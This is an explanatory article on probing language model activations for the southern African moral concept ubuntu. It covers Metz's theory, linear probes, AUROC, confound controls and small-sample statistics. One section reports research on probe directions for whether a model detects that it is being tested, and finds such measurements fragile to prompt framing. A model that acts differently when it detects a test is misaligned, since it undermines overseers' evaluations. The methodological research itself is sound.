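# Probing Language Models for Culturally Specific Moral Concepts

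## What it means to look for a moral concept inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It converts the text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists in many successive steps, and produces a probability for each possible next piece. Anyone with access to the network can record the numbers in between. Interpretability researchers study them, often to find out whether they encode some property of the text, such as its grammar or sentiment. Researchers can look for moral concepts in the same way, including culturally specific ones, which have an established use in one community but no exact equivalent in the majority vocabulary of the training data. Ubuntu, from southern Africa, is an example.

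One reason to ask is that models' moral answers vary little from culture to culture. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and machine-translated each summary into all 14 languages. Three people from the matching region wrote a moral for each of the 196 resulting passages. Seven language models did the same task, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. Five produced morals that were more alike across languages than the human ones, and the other two produced morals that matched the human ones poorly. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of the 14 morals from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

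Two people who shared a language wrote morals only slightly more similar than two people who did not, so the study is better evidence that models vary too little than evidence about what divides cultures. The models it tested are also no longer current. The result still leaves open whether the models do not encode the concepts that would make their answers differ, or encode them without any effect on the answers.

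### From text to activations

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the path through the stack as a residual stream, a running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a component called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms what has gathered at each position. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the sum is simple:

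*stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output*

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and position in the text. In the sentence "She sat with him until morning", the activation at "morning" at first reflects only that word. Some layers later, attention has added information from the earlier words, and the activation may encode that one person kept another company. Researchers therefore have to choose a layer and a position as well as a text.

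An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and the same geometry applies. A direction in that space is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives how far the activation lies along the direction. For example, the activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) give 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. If passages about kindness regularly give high totals and other passages give low ones, the direction separates kindness from the rest. Researchers usually find such weights by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled passages.

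Many concepts line up with a single direction, but researchers have also found representations that are not linear or that spread over several interacting parts of the space. Barez and colleagues call the single-direction idea a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Failing to find a direction is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a concept than finding one is that the model represents it.

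### Ubuntu and the concepts near it

The word *ubuntu* comes from the Nguni languages of South Africa and has cognates such as *hunhu* in Shona and *utu* in Swahili. It means roughly "humanness" and is often linked to the maxim "a person is a person through other persons". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz tried to turn it into a principle of right action in "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007), which was revised and reprinted in Ukpokolo's collection *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017).

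Metz starts from twelve moral judgments. Six are common to Africans and Westerners, such as the judgment that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money. Metz takes the other six to be more widespread in sub-Saharan Africa. They include the judgments that a community should decide by consensus, that criminal justice should put reconciliation ahead of retribution, and that it is wrong to keep apart from others and their customs. Metz argues that the principle that best accounts for all twelve is that an act is right insofar as it promotes harmony, which combines shared identity and good-will. People share an identity when they think of themselves as a "we", accept each other as members of it, and pursue common ends together. They show good-will when they wish each other well and act for each other's sake.

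Several more common concepts overlap with this one, and a researcher could mistake any of them for it. Care, in the sense of relieving someone's suffering, requires good-will but not a sense of "we". Members of a group can be loyal to each other, and share a sense of "we", without good-will towards anyone outside it. Metz's example is the party that enforced apartheid. Metz rejects solidarity, in the sense of standing by a group whose survival is under threat, as too narrow an interpretation of ubuntu, because keeping a promise or joining in a ritual can matter even when it does nothing for the worst-off.

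Suppose a man sends his sick neighbour enough money for the doctor and the medicine but refuses to visit. He has done most of what matters by the standard of care, but on Metz's account of ubuntu he has left something out, because he declines to share any part of life with his neighbour. Metz gives a more fanciful example in which two strangers sit in separate rooms and press buttons that benefit each other. They show good-will without shared identity, which Metz ranks below mutual help among people who recognise each other as members of one group. The neighbour example doesn't fully separate care from ubuntu, because many people would say that keeping the sick company is part of caring for them. A real test would need many cases that separate the two concepts in different ways.

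African philosophers disagree about what ubuntu means. Kwasi Wiredu and Kwame Gyekye, both from Ghana, tie African morality to human welfare, and on that reading the money matters a great deal. Mogobe Ramose and Augustine Shutte understand ubuntu as a call to become more fully human through one's relations with others, which Metz concedes is probably the dominant interpretation. In *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory* (2007), Metz answered four critics, including Ramose. He accepted another critic's point that a command only to promote harmony would permit treating people badly for small gains in harmony later.

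Other objections concern Metz's method. In *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, Futter argues that Metz's analysis cannot reconstruct ubuntu if ubuntu is a virtue concept, meaning a concept of good character. In *Humanness and Harmony*, Allais (2022) questions the sense in which the theory is African at all. Etieyibo (2016), in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, discusses the theory as an example of a culturally imperialistic way of doing African philosophy.

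Anyone who probes a model for ubuntu has to decide which passages illustrate it, and so has to take a side in this dispute. If the labels follow the welfare reading, finding that the model represents ubuntu as very close to care would not indicate an error. If they follow Metz, the same result would mean that the model's representation is missing the part about belonging together.

### Four possible findings

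Suppose a researcher collects passages that illustrate ubuntu, care, group loyalty and solidarity, and others with no moral content, then records a model's activations for each passage. Four results are possible.

| Finding | What the activations contain | The man who pays but will not visit |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No pattern common to the ubuntu passages | No consistent score |
| Merged with a related concept | One direction that serves for both, for example ubuntu and care | High, because he relieves a need |
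| Combination of related concepts | A weighted sum of directions for care, loyalty and solidarity | Middling: high on care, low on belonging |
| Distinct | A direction that the related ones cannot reproduce | Possibly low, in spite of the money |

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across different contexts. By that standard, a pattern that represents ubuntu should appear when the model processes stories about funerals, village meetings and shared work, including stories that never use the term. A pattern tied to the word alone would not count, and it might instead reflect Ubuntu, the widely used computer operating system.

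Metz's own account builds ubuntu out of two ingredients, good-will and shared identity, so a model might be about right if it encoded ubuntu as a combination of them. But the ingredients have to occur together, and a plain sum does not ensure that. For example, if the man who sends money scores 9 out of 10 for good-will and 1 for shared identity, and a neighbour who calls round and helps a little scores 5 for each, both total 10. On Metz's account, the neighbour comes closer to ubuntu. Changing the weights would only create the same problem for another pair of cases. A model that encoded ubuntu in Metz's sense would have to represent the two ingredients jointly.

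### What a model's answers leave open

The easiest test is to ask the model to define the concept. A good definition of ubuntu shows that the model can reproduce text about ubuntu, but not that it can apply the idea. To test whether it can, a researcher might describe a case in which a sick neighbour was left alone and check whether the model mentions this in its answer.

If the concept never appears in a model's answers, it may be missing, or it may be present and play no part in them. Barez and colleagues make the general point that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. A different question might have brought the concept out. When Wu and Piper rewrote their prompts in the language of each passage, the morals from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash varied more across languages and those from GPT-4o varied less, though the networks had not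 changed. Developers also train models after the initial stage to make them polite and safe, and that training may favour some kinds of moral answer over others that the network could equally produce.

Good answers are more informative. If a model consistently judges the refusal to visit to be wrong, and answers differently where only care is at stake, then its activations must also differ somewhere, because the answers are computed from them. This is evidence against the concept being "absent" or "merged". It does not show whether the model has a combination or a distinct concept, and the answers may partly result from a shortcut, such as a tendency to disapprove of anyone who "refuses" anything. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs can rely on radically different computations.

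Looking inside brings a difficulty of its own, since a classifier may recover information from activations that the model's later computation never uses.

### Moral Foundations Theory and AUROC

Most studies of morality inside language models take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that people classify acts using a small number of inherited templates. *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* lists five: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity (also called sanctity). A newer version of the theory's questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality, meaning reward according to merit. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that linear methods can recover the theory's categories from activations, particularly in the middle layers.

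Ubuntu has no category of its own in this scheme. Care would cover the money for the doctor, and loyalty would cover some of the belonging. A study that labels its passages only by foundation therefore cannot detect a distinct concept of ubuntu, even if the model encodes one.

It is also unclear how well the scheme fits outside the West. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality and value tests, reports limited evidence that the original questionnaire's five-part structure holds there. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025), which re-analysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana, notes that the newer version has had little validation in such countries. Language models also do badly in these places. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail,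 Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were furthest off for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026).

Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to report how well a direction or probe separates two sets of passages. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three ubuntu passages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three care passages score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The ubuntu passage scores higher in eight of the nine ubuntu–care pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

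The figure depends heavily on the negative examples. A direction might reach 0.98 when separating ubuntu passages from weather reports but only 0.55 when separating them from passages about care. These hypothetical results would suggest that the model registers some kind of moral content but hardly distinguishes ubuntu from care.

### Access to the model

All of this requires the activations, which outsiders cannot get for many models. Companies that offer a model through a website or a paid programming interface usually return little besides text. Outside researchers therefore work mainly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Limited computing power narrows the choice further. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) used only open-weight models with 7 to 123 billion parameters so that researchers with about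 80 gigabytes of graphics memory could repeat the work.

Even within that range, the models differed widely. Münker had them answer the newer moral foundations questionnaire as people from 19 cultures. Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model, gave significantly different answers between cultures on 34 of the 36 questions, while Mistral 7B, a French model, did so on only two. A finding about the inside of one model may not hold for another, and the most interesting models are often closed. In Wu and Piper's study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to human readings of the stories but still varied too little across languages, and outside researchers cannot record the activations of either model.

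## Training a linear probe for one concept

Researchers began using probes widely in the mid-2010s, mostly to look for grammar in neural networks. By 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers had catalogued a great deal of information that these simple classifiers could recover from activations. The same procedure works for ubuntu. Training changes only the probe and leaves the language model fixed.

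### Scenarios and labels

The probe needs short scenarios, some that illustrate ubuntu and some that do not. None should contain the word "ubuntu" or giveaway phrases such as "a person through other persons", since the probe could then succeed by detecting those words. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probed models for the dimensions along which people explain one another's behaviour, similarly used scenarios that avoid naming the dimension and vary in phrasing and characters.

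Writing example sentences in pairs gives more control. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, built 200 pairs of sentences that differ in only one or two mild words. In one pair, someone lies to their parents to "protect" or "humiliate" a younger brother. The two sentences in each pair differ in length by at most two words and share at least 60% of their content words, and neither contains any of 47 strongly charged words such as "murder". Meeting these rules took about five rounds of rewriting.

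An ubuntu pair might read "He brought his sick neighbour medicine and stayed to eat with the family" and "He brought his sick neighbour medicine and left before the family ate". A probe could predict the label from the words "stayed" and "left" alone, so other pairs should reverse which label each word goes with, for instance with a man who leaves the city to help his cousins bury their father.

People who grew up with the tradition should then label the scenarios. Existing datasets are little help because, as *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) acknowledges, annotated moral data comes overwhelmingly from Western, English-speaking populations. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, had three or four people label each example, and warns that this is too few to settle whether an act is right. Labellers for an ubuntu probe need only answer a narrower question, such as whether people in their community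 would see the act as showing ubuntu. If they split between Metz's reading and the welfare reading, the researcher can train a probe for each.

Having a language model write the scenarios for ubuntu risks circularity, because a model that conflates ubuntu with care would produce test scenarios that conflate them too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to expand hand-written examples for the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, and a language model to help filter the results. That approach may be reasonable for concepts such as care or fairness.

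### Recording activations and fitting the probe

The researcher runs each scenario through the model and saves the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) saved them at the last position of the prompt, where they can reflect the whole text. This gave 29 lists of 2,048 numbers for each question. Other studies, including both of Reblitz-Richardson's, average the activations over all positions. Averaging is less sensitive to an odd final token, but it can dilute a detail that appears only at the end of a story.

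The usual classifier is a logistic probe. It turns an activation *h* into a probability:

*p*(ubuntu | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *w·h* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. With labels *y* of 1 for ubuntu and 0 otherwise, training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + α‖*w*‖²

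over the *N* training scenarios. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term penalises large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula and chooses the strength of the penalty, α, on a separate development set.

A simpler method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of each group and subtracts:

*d* = mean(*h* for ubuntu scenarios) − mean(*h* for the others)

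The score of a new scenario is *d·h*. Both *w* and *d* are concept directions, but they can differ a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has only two numbers, A and B. Ubuntu scenarios average 2 higher on A and 1 higher on B, but for unrelated reasons A has a variance of 16 within each group, while B has a variance of 1. The difference of means is (2, 1), which gives more weight to A, the noisier number. If A and B are independent and follow bell curves, this direction has an AUROC of about 0.67. Dividing each difference by that number's variance gives weights of (0.125, 1) and an AUROC of about 0.79.

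*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the difference of means and this variance-adjusted direction as the two extremes of one family of directions. With plenty of data, a logistic probe tends towards the variance-adjusted direction.

The last step is to test the probe on types of scenario that were not used to fit it. A random split could put funerals in both the training and test sets, and the probe may then score well on the test funerals only because they resemble the training ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* left whole types of scenario out of training, and an ubuntu study could train on illness, harvests and quarrels and test on funerals. The researcher should also use development data to choose the layer before looking at the test scores, because the layer with the best test score out of 30 will look good partly by luck.

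### Choosing what to contrast with ubuntu

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of scenarios. Against neutral text, that may be moral content in general.

The choice of contrast sentences can strongly affect a probe's direction. In a study of moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, for six unrelated properties with no moral content, including verb tense and sentiment. When all six shared the same 40 neutral sentences as their contrast, the probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When each sentence had its own matched neutral partner, the average fell to 0.013, so most of the overlap had come from the shared contrast.

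Matched neutral scenarios control for topic and length but not for general moral content, which they lack. To isolate ubuntu, the comparison scenarios must also have moral content. Some must also involve care, because acts that show ubuntu often relieve someone's suffering. The solution is to write equal numbers of scenarios with both ubuntu and care, ubuntu without care, care without ubuntu, and neither.

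| | Care | No care |
|---|---|---|
| **Ubuntu** | A man brings his sick neighbour medicine and eats with the family every evening. | A man joins his neighbours in preparing a festival they all look forward to. |
| **No ubuntu** | A man pays for his sick neighbour's medicine but refuses to visit. | A man returns the extra change that a shopkeeper gave him by mistake. |

When every cell has the same number of scenarios, knowing whether a scenario involves care doesn't help predict whether it involves ubuntu. The honest customer's cell uses a moral scenario because a neutral one would make moral content a clue to ubuntu again. The labels follow Metz, and someone who ties ubuntu to human welfare might move the man who pays into the top row.

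Loyalty and solidarity need the same treatment. Crossing ubuntu with all three related concepts makes 16 cells, or 320 scenarios at 20 per cell, and some combinations will be hard to write convincingly. Names and places can also be confounds. If the ubuntu scenarios take place in KwaZulu-Natal and the rest in Ohio, the probe may learn to detect the location instead of ubuntu.

### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

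Accuracy alone cannot show whether a probe's score for ubuntu also partly measures care. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) proves this with a short example. Let *T* be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 if not. Let *N* be 1 if a nuisance attribute is present and 0 if not, where a nuisance attribute is a property other than the target that a probe may pick up because the two occur together. The example compares two scores, *T* and *T* + α*N*, where α is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty above.

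If ubuntu is the target, care is the nuisance, and α = 0.5, the mixed score is 1 or 1.5 for scenarios with ubuntu and 0 or 0.5 for scenarios without it. Every positive example still ranks above every negative one, so the mixed score has an AUROC of 1, the same as a score that tracks only ubuntu. But adding care to a scenario raises the mixed score by 0.5 even when nothing about ubuntu has changed.

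To find out how much this matters in practice, Klein probed two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings. For each model and setting, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes across seven depths, using differences of means, logistic probes with various penalties, and a third linear method. Each training sample had 2,000 texts, and the nuisance matched the target in 90% of them. In restaurant reviews, for example, praise for the service nearly always came with praise for the food.

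Klein then used test texts edited to change only the nuisance, such as biographies with the pronouns and first name swapped. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score after such an edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A value of 0 means the edit makes no net difference, and 1 means it moves the score as far as a change in the target would. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, to within 0.01.

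| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

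The best probes all had an AUROC above 0.96, but rewriting what a review said about the food could still move the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. On reviews where the opinions of the food and the service disagreed, the near-best probes for Qwen had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.69. Choosing the most accurate probe did not reliably avoid this problem, since the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

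In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation is more common when the opinion is negative, while the first person is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Yet when the training sample tied the first person to negative opinions, the probes picked it up at least as much as negation. A probe can therefore learn an association that exists only in the researcher's dataset, such as one between ubuntu and village settings.

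Klein repeated the experiment with training data in which the nuisance matched the target only half the time, as in the four equal cells above. The net sensitivity of the near-best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings. For the restaurant reviews it fell less, to between 0.02 and 0.28 in Qwen, and individual scores still moved by a median of 0.25 in one direction or the other. This is partly because the model's directions for service and food lie close together. The directions for ubuntu and care may also be close, in which case balanced cells would reduce the confusion between them but not eliminate it.

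If balanced training data is unavailable, a researcher can still choose among probes by their AUROC on the conflicting cases alone. For ubuntu, this measures whether a probe ranks the festival above the man who pays but will not visit. In the three settings with a real problem, this rule lowered sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. Removing the nuisance direction before fitting the probe lowered sensitivity further.

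Any edit disturbs a text a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. These moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06. A researcher studying ubuntu could change "medicine" to "tablets" and compare the effect with that of changing "refuses to visit" to "visits every day".

The edits are the weaker part of the evidence. Two language models screened them and often disagreed, and two others flagged 12–22% of the accepted negation edits as having changed the opinion or a fact, or broken the text. However, the ranking of the probes barely depended on the screening, and the argument about *T* + α*N* does not rely on the edits.

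### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

The text around a scenario can matter as much as the scenario itself. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to capture whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers usually build such a direction as a difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and kept the task inside the prompts identical to the byte.

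Across ten models, directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. The choice of pair also affected the conclusions. In four Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, larger models appeared more aware of being tested with 21 of the 36 pairs and less aware with the other 15.

Adding more tasks did not help, because the models reacted differently to different framings. Noël estimated that a reliable comparison between models would need about nine framings, whereas current practice uses one. For the Qwen2.5 models, Noël estimated that no number of framings would meet the usual standard of reliability. These estimates come from very few models, but the disagreement between directions appeared in all four model families that Noël measured.

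The best layer was also unstable. In a reanalysis of an earlier study, drawing a new sample of test items typically moved the best layer across a quarter of the network, and in one case across 83% of it. A claim that a model represents ubuntu "at layer 14" would need to be checked with similar resampling.

An ubuntu study that introduces every story with "Consider this situation in a South African village" runs the same risk. Using several introductions and several scenario writers would show how much the direction depends on wording. Varying the stories also gives some protection, but the study then needs more of them. A single item recovered almost the whole direction with Noël's fixed tasks (a cosine of 0.99) but very little of it with another study's more varied items (0.14).

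### Baselines for a high score

A probe might also do well because it has memorised its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever it appeared, and training probes to predict it. Because the labels were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising words.

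On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more flexible one, so the flexible probe's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's label. Researchers still use control tasks, including in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions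 for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe might have detected only how far the model had got in its reasoning, so the control task gave each position a random label.

For ubuntu, the likely shortcut is the type of scenario. To check for this, a researcher could give each type a random label, so that all funerals get one label, all harvests another, and so on, then train a probe on these labels and test it on new stories of the same types. If the probe did about as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones would be weak evidence that it detects ubuntu. Testing on scenario types left out of the training data removes the shortcut.

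Shuffling the labels completely is a cruder check that mainly catches errors in the procedure. *To See or To Please* (2026) did this with 1,000 activations from models that process images and text. Accuracy on held-out examples fell to about 48%, while the best accuracy with the real labels was at least 99%.

A word-count baseline is a classifier trained on how often each word occurs in a scenario, without using the language model. Its performance can therefore be explained without reference to what the model represents. On the test-awareness data that Noël examined, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.993. The words "choice" and "choices" marked the tests, which were multiple-choice questions.

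On Reblitz-Richardson's sentence pairs, the word-count baseline reached 86% accuracy when the two sentences differed by one morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted"). On pairs with mild words, it reached 63%, while a probe on the activations of OLMo-2 1B reached 86%. In the clearest test, which trained on three kinds of pair and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words, the probe scored 85% and word counts 60%. The activations contained information about the moral difference between sentences beyond the words that marked it, though the pairs tested right against wrong in general and not any one moral concept.

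An untrained model provides another baseline. Its weights are random, but it still converts different words into different activations, so a probe can learn something from vocabulary. OLMo's developers publish snapshots of the model from throughout training, so Reblitz-Richardson could run the loaded-word probe on each. Accuracy was 59% before training and 94% after 4,000 steps. If a probe for ubuntu did equally well before and after training, whatever the probe detected could not have been learned by the model.

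### Too few scenarios

Writing careful scenarios and having several people label each one is expensive, so a study of ubuntu will probably be small. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for moral foundations had 64 training examples each, with 2,048 numbers in each activation vector. Such a probe has 2,049 adjustable values, counting the constant, but only 64 examples to fit. Unless some of the vectors are exact combinations of others, it can fit all 64 under any labelling, even a random one. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked small training sets from six datasets at 28 layers each and found a perfect linear boundary in 152 of the 168 cases. A perfect score on the training scenarios is therefore not evidence that a probe has found the concept.

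Many boundaries will fit equally well, and the fitting method picks one of them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes that a logistic probe tends towards the boundary with the widest margin as the penalty shrinks. That boundary depends on the few scenarios nearest to it, so replacing them could change the probe's direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested for this by refitting the probe on 200 resamples of the training pairs. In the later layers, the new directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original, with one slight exception, but in the early layers most fell short of that. A stronger penalty or compressing the activations first can help. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reduced 2,048 numbers to 16, and computed the reduction from the training examples alone to avoid leakage from the test set.

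Small test sets also make a probe's accuracy hard to estimate. Suppose a probe for ubuntu classifies 14 of 16 held-out scenarios correctly, or 87.5%. Someone guessing would do that well only about once in 480 attempts, so the probe is very likely better than chance, but its true accuracy is much less certain. The textbook 95% interval, which assumes a bell curve, runs from 0.71 to 1.04, although accuracy can't exceed 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that method for small samples. The Wilson interval, which is better, runs from about 0.64 to 0.97. Its lower end is hardly better than the 63% that word counts achieved on Reblitz-Richardson's mild-word pairs. With 175 correct out of 200, the same accuracy, the interval would narrow to 0.82 to 0.91.

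A perfect score on a small test set is also imprecise. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for moral foundations all reached 100% at some layer, but on as few as 16 test items, and the exact 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 16 extends down to about 79%. Accuracy also can't be used to distinguish between probes that all score 100%. In the other study, Reblitz-Richardson proposes adding random noise to the test activations and recording how much it takes to bring accuracy below 60%. Three versions of a model, fine-tuned on different texts, had almost the same accuracy (74–75%) but tolerated different amounts of noise. Noise tolerance is harder to compare across layers, because later layers have larger activations, which the same noise disturbs less.

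### What a failed probe means

If the probe does no better than chance, the model may have no concept of ubuntu, or the labels may be inconsistent, the sample too small, or the layer or position wrong. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a negative result shows only that a linear classifier could not recover the property at the chosen point.

A concept's rarity in the training data may also affect the form in which a model stores it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined 25 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from the model's activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") to its activation just before the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and counted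 how often the model's answer changed as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

These edits succeeded more often when subject and answer had appeared together more often in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82. They worked at least 90% of the time on average once the pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. A model could still recall facts below its threshold. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a given star correctly 84% of the time, although star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The linear edits worked in 44% of those cases.

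A model might answer questions about ubuntu well without representing it in a simple linear form, as OLMo-7B does with constellations. This is only an analogy, because Merullo and colleagues studied facts, not moral concepts, and only two of their relations had accuracy far above the success of the edits. The frequency of ubuntu would also be hard to estimate, since a count of the word would include mentions of the operating system and leave out stories that show the idea without naming it.

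Even some common properties take more than one direction to represent. A model that breaks text into lines has to track how many characters it has written, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that one model represents this count along a curve. The researchers trained a probe for each of 150 counts, and it took six dimensions to capture 82% of the variation among the probes' weights. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the row number in a table needed one to four dimensions, depending on the model.

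Ubuntu could be hard to detect with a linear probe if Metz is right that it requires both good-will and shared identity. A weighted sum of the two can identify scenarios that have both if each is simply present or absent, but not reliably if they come in degrees. The probe could therefore do poorly on a model that encodes good-will and shared identity accurately but has no single direction for their combination.

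A more flexible probe could find a curved pattern, but it needs more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared linear probes with two nonlinear kinds on 300 examples, in 72 combinations of model, type of social bias and strength of signal. The linear probes detected the bias in 69 combinations, and the two nonlinear kinds detected it in 46 and 53. Flexible probes also memorised most easily in Hewitt and Liang's experiment.

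A more useful test is to run the same procedure on a concept that the model almost certainly represents. If a probe for care succeeds with the same labellers, layers and number of scenarios, a general fault in the method is less likely to explain the failure with ubuntu. The remaining explanations are that the model lacks the concept, that it stores the concept in a form a linear probe cannot recover, or that the labellers agreed about care but not about ubuntu. The researcher can check the last explanation by comparing the labellers' answers.

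## Whether the concept is encoded separately from related ones

Even a well-tested probe for ubuntu could be detecting a mixture of care and loyalty. To check, a researcher can train a probe for each of the three concepts and measure the angles between the directions they learn. However, these directions can also differ because of chance, topic or writing style.

### Comparing directions

The usual measure is again cosine similarity. For two directions *u* and *v*,

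cos(*u*, *v*) = *u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. Opposite directions have a cosine of −1. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.2 is far more than chance would produce. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction that lies along the other. If ubuntu has a cosine of 0.5 with care, care accounts for 25% of the ubuntu direction.

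The model may also build ubuntu from care and loyalty together. All the weighted sums of those two directions form a plane. If ubuntu has cosine *a* with care and *b* with loyalty, and those two have cosine *c* with each other, the share of the ubuntu direction that lies in the plane is

*S* = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²)

With the invented values *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2, this is (0.25 + 0.16 − 0.08) / 0.96, or about 34%. Adding 25% and 16% to get 41% would count the overlap between care and loyalty twice.

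The 34% for ubuntu would mean little until the researcher had repeated the calculation with other moral concepts, such as fairness and purity, in place of care and loyalty. Moral concepts tend to resemble each other, so a random plane, which would account for only 0.05% of a direction in 4,000 dimensions, is too easy a baseline to beat. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found the same problem in mathematics, where definitions specify exactly what a concept is made of. For 14 mathematical structures, the best combination of the concepts in the definition explained about 20% of the structure's direction, while randomly chosen mathematical concepts explained 12–17%.

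For a larger set of directions, researchers often report the effective dimension, the number of perpendicular axes needed to account for most of the variation (commonly 90%) among them.

Ordinary cosine gives equal weight to every dimension, including those in which the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that weights dimensions by how the activations vary and covary. This weighted cosine between two probes' directions equals the correlation between their scores on the test texts. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83, because most of the variation in both scores comes from the first number. Ying and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements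 of several kinds. Across pairs of probes, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

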